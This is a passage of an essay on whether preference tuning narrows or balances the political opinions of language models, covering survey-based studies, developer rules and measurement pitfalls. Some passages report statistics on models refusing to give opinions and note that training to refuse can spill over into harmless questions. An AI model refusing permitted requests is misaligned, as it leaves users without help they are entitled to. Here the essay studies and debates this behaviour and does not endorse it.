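To show the effect on the public, suppose also that 10% of users on each side defer to the assistant. They adopt its verdict if it gives one, split evenly if it presents both sides, and keep their views if it declines. The 10% is invented, and the real figure would depend on the topic and how the assistant argues.

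| Policy | What each user receives | Verdicts given | Users given a verdict they disagree with | Users opposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample a verdict | One opinion, chosen by chance | 600,000 against, 400,000 for | 480,000 | 60% |
| Give the majority view | The case against | 1,000,000 against | 400,000 | 64% |
| Give both sides | The main arguments for and against | None | None | 59% |
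| Decline | Nothing on the question | None | None | 60% |

Sampling preserves the country's mix of opinion, but each user sees only one verdict, with no sign that the next person may get the opposite. A user who asks twice has a 48% chance of getting two different verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that models already give confident but inconsistent advice and that this affects people's judgements; sampling would make this inconsistency part of the design.

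Always giving the majority view is consistent, and it agrees with 600,000 users instead of 520,000. But if the same people asked ten times and 10% deferred to the answer each time, support for compulsory voting would fall from 40% to about 14%. The real fall would be smaller because people have other sources of opinion, but critics of a single default opinion worry about this effect.

Presenting both sides of a political question gives users more to think about than a verdict does. Declining to answer gives them nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, think it is reasonable for a mainstream product to refuse to give an opinion on most political questions. They also argue that developers should in principle be able to tune a chatbot to behave however they want, even if that behaviour is far from the statistics of the pretraining data.

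They gave ChatGPT 62 political statements, and it refused to give an opinion on 84% of them when running GPT-4 and 53% when running GPT-3.5. They counted replies that described different viewpoints without taking one as refusals. They warn that training a model to refuse can also make it refuse harmless questions.

### When the minority is wrong

Now suppose the million users ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It doesn't, but suppose that 40% of the public believes it does.

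Sampling gives 400,000 people a false answer. Always stating the majority view gives everyone a true answer, but only because the majority happens to be right. If the split were reversed, that policy would misinform all million users, while sampling would misinform 600,000. Presenting both sides as equals tells a million people that a false answer is a reasonable alternative. Declining to answer would earn a perfect score for truthfulness on *TruthfulQA* because it misinforms nobody, but it doesn't help anyone either.

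A model that follows the evidence gives a million correct answers, however opinion is split. Sampling leaves public opinion as it was, which counted in its favour on compulsory voting, but here it leaves 40% of people in error.

The case against imitation is therefore much stronger for facts than for values, and a developer has to decide which kind of question a user has asked. This is harder when factual questions become political. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's article pointed out that this had happened with the effectiveness of Covid vaccines. A model trained to avoid political opinions might stop answering whether the vaccines work, or might give both sides even though evidence can settle the question.

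### Whose judgement replaces the web's

If web text is a poor guide, someone has to choose another, and in preference tuning the labellers and the company that instructs them make that choice. Critics can fairly object that this replaces the bias of millions of writers with that of a few raters and one firm. Sorensen and colleagues quote a description of RLHF as "preference-based utilitarianism", and the result depends on whose preferences are used.

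Narayanan and Kapoor favour tuning but share the concern about concentration. They write that a small number of developers set policies that will affect billions of people. The developers also have their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies had to deal with the Trump administration's new procurement rules, and that complaints of bias had become a serious business risk. A company in that position might adjust its model to please whoever is in office.

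Defenders of preference tuning can reply that people can read and dispute a published rule, whereas nobody chose the mix of opinions on the web. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that increasingly capable AI needs a clear public framework, and that people outside the company should be able to help shape it.

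That help has been limited so far. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it described pilot studies with about 1,000 people and acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It made further changes in September 2025 using public input, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Outsiders can criticise the published rules, but OpenAI still decides what they are.

### The developers' rules on contested topics

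According to OpenAI's summary of the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, models should avoid steering users with an agenda, and should be objective by default while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. The more specific rules listed in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. A revision on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions like the one about government lies.

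Under the rules in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should use neutral terms where possible, and should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should remain factually accurate on every topic and, if a user asks, give the best case for most viewpoints in terms that people who hold them would recognise and support.

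Both companies have therefore rejected random sampling as a way to answer political questions. They ask for accuracy on matters of fact, and their rules come closest to giving both sides on matters of value.

Anthropic puts some of this into the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation, and some into training. Anthropic's "character training" uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit written traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is discussing topics such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. If this training works, Claude will rarely give a verdict on abortion, so it will do badly by the standard of distributional pluralism by design.

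These rules are defaults. OpenAI lets users and developers override many of its guidelines, and Anthropic does not require businesses that build on Claude to follow its standards for political topics. A tuned model that is even-handed in the company's app could therefore be partisan in somebody else's.

### Tests of even-handedness

In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Some prompts asked for a persuasive essay, others for an analysis, a joke or an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

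Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal.

A model can be even-handed in this sense without giving both sides in one reply. Anthropic measured separately how often replies acknowledged opposing views, and the highest rate was only 46%, for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35% of replies. Both models often argued for whichever side the user requested, about equally well, without mentioning the other, which is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism.

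Refusals were rare, at 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Llama 4, the highest rate of the six models. Grok 4 almost never refused. So tuning has not generally made these models unwilling to argue for one side, at least for single requests about American politics.

The ranking is less certain than the percentages make it look. Anthropic ran the Claude models with their system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. It also chose the criteria and used its own model as the main grader. But when Anthropic used GPT-5 as the grader, the results were broadly similar, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

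The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. So even capable graders can disagree about whether a polite non-answer is fair.

OpenAI's more recent test covers the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts to test 225 parts of the document and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, scored 87%. The test averages fewer than three prompts per part, so the overall score is weak evidence of how the models handle contested topics. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

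Researchers have begun to check such claims from outside. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether a developer's published rules, its models, and its models acting as judges are consistent with each other. This can show that a company fails to meet its own standard, but not whether the standard is fair.

Both companies' tests are evidence that tuned assistants can treat opposing requests about equally well. But neither test compares a tuned model with its pretrained version, so they can't show that tuning made the models fairer than imitation would have.

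### Whether an answer can be neutral

To balance an answer, someone has to decide which sides to include, how much space each gets and what counts as settled. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It trains Claude to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones, a contrast that describes many American disputes well but poorly fits an argument between two religious parties. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a related criticism, that OpenAI can't separate the "important context" it wants models to provide from the controversy itself.

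A model can't avoid the problem by refusing to answer subjective questions. Santurkar and colleagues argue that any response to such a question, including a refusal, encodes an opinion. Refusing to discuss whether a minority should have equal rights, for instance, treats the matter as open to reasonable doubt. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article objected that a model trained to withhold opinions keeps whatever slant it had, which may still affect its analysis. People might then trust the analysis more because it looks impartial.

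John Rawls distinguished two kinds of state neutrality. A state is neutral in aim if it does not set out to favour any particular view of the good life, and neutral in effect if it does not influence which views gain or lose followers. He thought neutrality of effect was impracticable. The developers' rules mostly concern aim and conduct. They require a model not to push an agenda and to help each side equally well. The last column of the table measures effect, and by that measure the balanced answer was not neutral. It moved opposition to compulsory voting from 60% to 59%, because users who deferred to it split evenly although the public did not.

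In the example, sampling and declining both had a neutral effect, but sampling gave poor advice and declining gave none. A neutral effect also has little appeal on factual questions, where a good answer should change the minds of people who are wrong. Sorensen and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral and argue more modestly that a pluralistic answer can be fairer than picking one side.

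They suggest giving each answer along with its level of support or certainty, though they note that models struggle to do this. On compulsory voting, the assistant could add that 60% of the public is opposed. On knuckle cracking, it could say that many people believe it causes arthritis but the evidence is against this. This reduces false balance, but it again puts some pressure on people to adopt the majority view, since they may take a view's popularity as a reason to hold it.

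Tuning is hardest to defend when only a small minority holds an opinion. Suppose 57% of the public take one side on compulsory voting, 38% take the other, and 5% want to replace elections with lotteries. A model that sampled opinions in these proportions would present the lottery idea to 50,000 of a million users, while an ordinary two-sided summary would present it to none. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that chatbots could narrow the range of acceptable speech by telling millions of users that certain opinions are off limits. Leaving those opinions out could have a similar effect.

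Both companies' rules offer a partial remedy, since a user who asks for an argument for an unusual view should get a good one. This works well for people who already know of the view, but someone who has never come across the idea of choosing legislators by lottery is unlikely to ask for arguments in its favour.

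## The case that tuning moves disagreement into single answers

A model that always gives the same two-sided answer looks narrow in a survey comparison because its samples are all alike, even though every reader sees both sides. If tuned models mostly answer this way, tuning may have moved the disagreement that critics count as lost into each answer. Tuning would then reduce distributional pluralism but increase Overton pluralism, and little useful content would be lost.

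The main evidence for this view comes from *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by Lake, Choi and Durrett.

### Longer answers that resemble each other

The researchers compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: the pretrained model, the tuned chat model, and the pretrained model with a prompt of instructions and three example exchanges. The prompted version shows how much a model's answers can change without further training. Each version gave five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as a request for help with time management.

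To measure how alike the five answers were, the researchers reduced each one to its set of word stems, so that "vote" and "voting" count as one word. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of stems the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The score ranges from 0, for no stems in common, to 1, for identical sets of stems. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Version | Similarity | Length in words | Helpfulness |
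|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Pretrained | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 |
| Controversial | Pretrained with examples | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 |
| Controversial | Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 |
| Open-ended | Pretrained | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended | Pretrained with examples | 0.24 | 261 | 4.34 |
| Open-ended | Chat | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |

On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were about twice as similar to each other as the pretrained model's and eleven times as long. The extra length may hold several views or a longer argument for one. Similar answers are not always long, however. GPT-3.5 Turbo, included for comparison, had the most similar answers to the controversial questions (0.45) but averaged only 98 words.

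Word overlap is also a poor guide to whether two answers agree. When asked whether Pluto is a planet, the pretrained model produced one sentence saying it is not, and the chat model produced several paragraphs explaining why astronomers class it as a dwarf planet. The two answers reach the same conclusion but scored 0.02 for similarity.

### Whether the chat model left out anything useful

The researchers next looked for information that appeared in the pretrained model's answers but not in the chat model's. They compared each chat answer with five answers from the pretrained model, measuring word overlap and having GPT-4 rate how much of each pretrained answer's information the chat answer covered. If tuning had discarded good material, some pretrained answers would be both helpful and poorly covered. The researchers found little sign of this. The answers with the most new information tended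 to be unhelpful, and one was a block of computer data.

This result is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because the researchers plot it for the 50 open-ended questions. There is little reason for tuning to suppress a view about time management. GPT-4 also judged helpfulness partly by whether an answer offered a relevant solution, so a blunt one-line opinion would probably score badly however many people shared it.

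Five samples are also too few to catch rare views. If the pretrained model expresses an opinion in 5% of its answers, five samples have only a 23% chance of including it. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even likelier and so probably made rare views even rarer. The test could therefore detect the loss of a common answer much more easily than the loss of a minority one.

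### Yes, no or both

GPT-4 also sorted every answer to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" (the answer gave information from each side) or "other" (it was off-topic or did not answer). Most of the pretrained model's answers were "yes" or "no", while the chat model's answers were "both" far more often.

The researchers then calculated the entropy of the five labels for each question. Three yeses and two noes have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while five identical labels have an entropy of zero, whether they are all "yes" or all "both". The chat model's labels were much more consistent than the pretrained model's, but in many cases it consistently presented two sides. This is the best argument against treating lower entropy as proof that opinions have disappeared.

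The label "both" covers answers of very different quality, though. GPT-4 sorted the answers under instructions to ignore factual accuracy, and one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. An answer that treated this as an open question would count as "both", just like a fair summary of the arguments about gun control. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of Overton pluralism requires the views to be reasonable, so it would exclude the answer about the ark.

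Another question was whether the entropy of the universe always increases. The chat model first said it always will, then concluded that it "does not necessarily always increase". The model only contradicted itself, so a reader learns nothing about a real dispute.

GPT-4 may also have miscounted. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that leading models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misclassify concessions. An essay for banning cars that admits "some shop owners will lose trade" still argues for one side, but a model that misreads the concession might label it "both". The researchers checked a small number of GPT-4's quality ratings by hand and generally agreed with its rankings, but this doesn't show that the stance labels were right.

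Even an accurate, balanced answer leaves out how many people hold each position. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets, where 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An answer that describes all three positions satisfies Overton pluralism, but it would read the same if the split were 90, 8 and 2. A user could ask the model for the percentages, but that tests what it knows about public opinion, not what the balanced answer conveys.

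### Getting the same answers from the pretrained model

To investigate where the longer answers come from, the researchers also tried to make the pretrained model imitate the chat model, using increasingly informative prompts. They had it answer each question five times and kept the answer worded most like a chat answer.

On the controversial questions, this best match scored 0.11 without examples, 0.24 with examples written by people, and 0.27 with the chat model's own answers to similar questions. It rose to 0.31 when the prompt also included a short summary of the answer to be imitated. Two answers by the chat model to the same question scored 0.36 on average. On the open-ended questions, the prompted model scored 0.33, almost as high as the chat model's 0.34. The researchers conclude that tuning brings out a useful part of what the pretrained model could already produce and adds little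 to it.

The comparison favors the pretrained model because it sets that model's best of five attempts against an average. With the summary in the prompt, the pretrained model averaged only 0.25 on the controversial questions. The summary also supplies much of the answer's content. So the experiment shows that the pretrained model can write this kind of answer with a lot of guidance, but not that it would often do so unaided.

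Still, if a prompt can produce a balanced answer, a developer choosing between the two kinds of pluralism may not have to give up the pretrained model's spread of opinion to get balanced answers. That would not mean a prompt can restore the spread in a tuned model.

The researchers studied only English questions and models with no more than 7 billion parameters, all now several generations old. They found no evidence that tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints on their questions, but they warn against assuming that models will handle diverse views well in high-stakes settings. Their method also can't detect views that the pretrained model never expressed.

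### When the user wants one answer

A two-sided answer doesn't help someone who has to pick one option, and users can ask a model to stop hedging and choose. Suppose a pretrained model opposes compulsory voting in 60 out of 100 answers and supports it in 40. After tuning, it explains both sides when asked an open question but opposes compulsory voting in 99 out of 100 one-word answers. Tuning would then have almost eliminated the disagreement from the one-word answers while
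preserving it in the open ones.

Lake and colleagues let the models answer freely, so their experiment can't rule this out. OpinionQA suggests that it happens in at least some models, because text-davinci-003's multiple-choice answers were so lopsided. There is a separate dispute about how much weight such forced choices deserve, but users do sometimes ask for them.

A user can also ask a model to argue for one side. *POW* (2025), a study of models' "political Overton windows", found that most of the models it examined took left-leaning, liberal positions by default. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. They more readily argued for stronger versions of their default views. Anthropic's test of even-handedness gave more favourable results, but a model could score well on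 it while refusing to defend authoritarianism.

In the *POW* results, Meta's Llama 4 models would defend a wider range of positions than its Llama 2 models. The limits on what tuned models will defend therefore vary between generations, and some of these limits probably reflect developers' choices.

### Asking people whether an answer includes their view

The yes-or-no format is too simple for many political questions. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, criticise it as unrealistic and test tuned models against a wider range of views. They gave 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60, on subjects such as healthcare, religion and family. Participants wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements.

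The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar views. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group holding it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. The model's score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered two of them would score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity, so if 61% of participants held one of those two views and 5% held the other, the answer would score 0.66.

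Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' average score was 0.39, and the best model, DeepSeek V3, scored about 0.42. An answer that satisfied just one group per question would have scored 0.169, so the models' answers usually satisfied more than one group. This supports part of Lake and colleagues' claim with evidence from newer and much larger models. But most viewpoints went uncovered, and even all eight models' answers combined covered only 0.687.

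The weighted scores are less favorable to the models, which averaged 0.48, whereas an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. The researchers suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

Some of the groups counted as viewpoints were also tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and on defunding the police the method divided them into 17 groups averaging fewer than four people. On diversity programmes, the only group that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer satisfied was one person, or 1.7% of participants. A low score may mean that an answer missed a few idiosyncratic opinions, or that people with strong views did not feel represented by a balanced summary. The study included no pretrained models, so it can't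 show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with another study's ratings of political slant. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality, though with only seven models this could easily be chance. Still, the two qualities are clearly distinct, since a vague centrist answer may seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views.

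Automated judges don't yet fully replace the participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the overall ranking fairly well, but on the 15 political questions it estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage at 0.329, compared with 0.226 from the participants' ratings.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) broke people's free-form responses into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer included. It found that models covered the range of views less well when the prompt disclosed the user's own belief, so the people most likely to benefit from hearing another side may be less likely to hear it.

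A model may also mention the topics people discuss without presenting their views on them. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews in various personas, which together mentioned 98% of the topics in human reviews. But all the models tested covered a considerably smaller share of the human reviewers' whole perspectives. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) says that existing measures of Overton pluralism don't show which topics models leave out.

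### Training a model to include more views

In Llama 2, two-sided answers were a by-product of general tuning, but developers can also reward them directly. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small, already tuned models on example answers that listed several perspectives and ended with a summary of them. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning.

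The main reward was for coverage, the share of perspectives on a reference list that the model's answer matched. A smaller reward was for making the perspectives distinct. When the researchers removed the smaller reward, answers kept getting longer during training but coverage hardly changed, because the model padded its answers with repetition. The growth from 37 to 412 words in Llama 2 therefore may not mean that the number of views grew.

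In the researchers' own test, a separate model estimated how strongly each answer supported the reference perspectives. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 27.3 when told to give several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without that instruction, while GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with it. On a modified version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, judged by another Gemini model, Qwen3's score rose from 0.337 to 0.428, just below GPT-5.4's 0.441. Training for coverage also helped on new questions, but by much less, and answers still missed more than half the viewpoints.

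These results show that reinforcement learning can increase the variety within an answer if it rewards variety, but they don't show that people hold the added views. A language model generated the original reference perspectives, which people later reviewed. The researchers used language models to add more until every situation had at least five. Some situations may not have five reasonable sides, so a model trained this way could learn to invent disagreement.

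Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people support. If people hold five views and a model lists ten, including four of the five, its coverage is 80% but its validity is 40%. Fu and colleagues' reward has no term for validity, so adding a view that nobody holds does not lower the reward as long as the view differs from the others.

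## The case that the difference comes from the test, and how to compare the two models

Pretrained and tuned models both have drawbacks for a study of opinions. The pretrained model gives the better picture of what the training text taught, but few people use one, and companies with closed models seldom release their pretrained versions. Users get the tuned model's answers, but those answers mix the model's knowledge with the developer's restrictions and a learned way of phrasing things. Suppose a tuned model doesn't answer when asked whether the rich pay too much tax. It may have learned a rule against giving political opinions or a habit of summarising both sides, and it may still be able to estimate how the public would answer.

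Comparing the two models is useful only if the test works equally well on both. Sceptics doubt that it does, because they think much of the reported difference comes from how models react to lettered options, forced choices and small changes in wording, and is therefore weak evidence about their opinions.

### Answers that follow the letters

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey, to 43 models. They compared the models' token probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions are a good check of whether a model responds to content because some divide people much more evenly than others. Respondents split almost evenly between male and female, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A model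 that responds to content should therefore give much more spread-out answers to the first question than to the second. The pretrained models' answers were about equally spread out on both.

The letters labelling the options were a large part of the reason. Every model chose option A either more often or less often than it would have if the letter made no difference, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to choose A nearly all the time. "A" is also a common first word in English sentences. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models started choosing "I". With labels such as R, S and N, models favoured particular letters less but particular positions in the list more. Tuned and pretrained models were about equally biased towards A.

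A model might give option A, the first one listed, 80% of its probability on a yes-or-no question, whatever A stands for. It would seem to favour "yes" by 80 to 20 when "yes" is listed first, and "no" by the same margin when the order is reversed. Another model might give "yes" 80% in both orders. A researcher who only listed "yes" first couldn't tell the two models apart, although only the second has anything resembling an opinion.

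Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for this by averaging each model's answers over the possible orders. The pretrained models' answers were then split almost perfectly evenly among the options, on every question and at every model size. The spread of the tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but it was generally still wider than that of the census respondents' answers. Tuning didn't consistently bring the answers closer to the census, and seemed to help only in models above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

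This suggests a different reading of OpinionQA. A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. In the polls behind OpinionQA, moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics were the most evenly divided groups in their categories, while widowed people and people aged 65 or over were the least. The pretrained models matched the most divided groups best and the least divided groups badly, which could happen even if the models had learned nothing about these groups.

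Near-even answers may also explain why the small model ada outscored davinci, since an even split can score well without reflecting any information about people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't discuss this pair, and one of their results counts against the explanation. Before they corrected for answer order, small models usually gave less even answers than large ones because the small models kept choosing the same letter, so the explanation works only if ada was an exception.

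OpenAI's tuned models still scored well below the pretrained ones when the answer options were shuffled. But as Santurkar and colleagues describe that check, each question had only one random order. A single shuffle changes which answer has the letter a model tends to pick, but it doesn't cancel the bias, so a model that always picked A would still score badly.

The census study mainly asked for facts about an unnamed person, such as age and income, rather than opinions. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the work on the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA surveys, where every model they tried was closer to an even split than to any human group. But they left OpenAI's models out of that part to save money, so text-davinci-003, which supplied much of the evidence for narrowing, never went through the full correction on opinion questions. There is some reason to think its answers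 reflected more than a preference for certain answer letters, because they came close to the most common opinions of liberals and moderates, which would be unlikely if the model had merely followed the letters.

### Forced choices and free answers

Another objection is to making the model choose. The Political Compass Test asks people whether they agree with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The four options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. The answers place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

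The researchers removed that instruction and gave the test to ten tuned models. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never picked an option. A version of Mistral 7B picked one most often, for 75.8% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option, a kind of reply that a study forcing a choice would not record. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals to answer. In 63, the model argued for both sides, which fits the claim that tuned models put disagreement into single answers.

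Prompts that tried to force a choice also worked better on some models than on others. GPT-4 almost never picked an option, even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job. Llama 2 models picked one when given plain instructions, but stopped doing so when the prompt added a threat of this kind. A researcher who analyses only the valid answers may therefore be comparing models on quite different sets of statements.

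The researchers tried ten wordings of the question on the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of asking how it perceived each statement, moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. This shift exceeds the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under some wordings and disagreed under others. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

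Röttger and colleagues then asked the same two models to write a blog post, opinion piece or similar text about each statement, still taking a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice test to mostly disagreeing in its free writing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The researchers report that these changes mostly moved the models to the right on economic questions and in a libertarian direction on social ones. But because every change was from agreement to disagreement, much of the apparent political movement could come from a general habit of agreeing with statements in questionnaires or of disputing them in essays.

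The models didn't give consistent opinions when writing freely either. Changing the writing task reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 statements and Mistral's on 10. Every model in the study had already been tuned, so we can't tell from these results whether pretrained models are more or less sensitive to the test.

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, came closer to that question by training models further. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between conditions, although "factor analysis" usually means a search for hidden traits behind people's answers. They started with four tuned open models. Settings that control the output's randomness hardly affected the scores, but the prompt's wording often did. They then trained each model on eight datasets, four with political text and four without,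 and collected 2,693 test results.

The scores often changed significantly after this training, about as often with neutral text as with political text. Llama 3's social score, for instance, changed after training on all four neutral datasets and on three of the four political ones. A second questionnaire, the 8 Values Test, gave similar results. So a change in a model's score after tuning doesn't show that the model learned political views from the tuning data. The study doesn't measure the effect of preference tuning on a pretrained model, because its "base" models had already been instruction-tuned. A statistically significant change can also be small.

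*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass. It concedes that fixed choices miss the richness of open answers, but argues that they let researchers compare many models consistently. It cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction on several tests. This is a reasonable case for using the Political Compass to find the direction of a lean, though the tests could agree because they share a format. I would be much more reluctant to use it to compare distances on the chart.

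### Which findings hold up

These objections most weaken claims about which groups a model represents. Near-even answers could explain both the pretrained models' best matches and much of their lead over tuned models.

The finding that OpenAI's tuned models moved towards liberals is harder to judge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that it could result from letter and order biases. Near-even answers can't explain it, because a model that gave them would match moderates best, but text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. To settle the matter, researchers would have to rerun that model with the options in every order.

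The evidence for narrowing is stronger, because it doesn't all depend on lettered options. In the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the models answered in their own words, and the tuned model's replies were still much more alike. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models playing the same persona gave the same answer every time to more than half the questions in an opinion survey. A forced choice is also still good evidence of what users get when they demand a one-word answer. But how much narrowing a researcher finds, and even which model seems most affected, depends on how the researcher asks for opinions.

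### How the method changes the ranking

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how well five tuned models could reproduce the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The prompt named the group and sometimes included that group's answers to five similar questions.

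The researchers looked up the token probabilities of the option letters, asked the models for a string of 30 simulated answers in the form "ABBBA", and asked them for percentages. They also tried temperature scaling, which here flattens the token probabilities without changing which option ranks highest. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers, so lower is better. An even split across the options scores 0.363.

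| Model | Token probabilities | Flattened token probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Anthropic's Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

Of the first three models, GPT-3.5 did best and GPT-4 worst when scored by token probabilities, but the order reversed when they were scored by stated percentages. GPT-4 did much worse than an even split on the first measure and much better on the second. Opus came first when it stated percentages but fourth out of five when it had to produce a string of answers.

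Flattening GPT-4's token probabilities halved its error. Flattening doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the probabilities must have contained useful information about which answers were popular, while giving far too much weight to the top one. Llama 3 improved little with flattening, so overconfidence was probably not its only problem.

A simpler experiment shows that these errors can occur for reasons other than ignorance of public opinion. Meister and colleagues gave a model the exact probability of heads for a biased coin, then asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" were still badly wrong. When the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages, its answers were much more accurate.

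Stated percentages also have limits, because they measure what a model can report about a group, not the opinion it gives a user who asks for one. The accuracy was also unimpressive by human standards. On the OpinionQA and book questions, people who guessed the percentages scored 0.250, against 0.204 for GPT-4, and Meister and colleagues note that nobody would base a social survey on such guesses. Because they tested no pretrained models, their results can't show how much accuracy any model gained or lost through tuning.

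*Survey Response Generation* (2025) also gives reason not to rely on one method. It compared several ways of getting closed-ended answers from models. Stated percentages did best on one measure of how well models matched groups of people, but letting models answer freely and classifying their replies afterwards did better on another.

### A procedure for the comparison

A researcher could guard against most of these problems as follows.

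1. Use matched checkpoints, meaning copies of one model saved at different points in its training. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes OLMo 2 at the same four stages that Jang and colleagues compared, which makes it possible to separate preference tuning from the rest of post-training.

2. Put a few example questions and answers in the pretrained model's prompt, as Sorensen and colleagues did. Choose examples on neutral subjects and vary which options they select, because the model may copy the pattern. Run the tuned model with the same examples as well as without them. Otherwise, the examples themselves could account for part of the difference.

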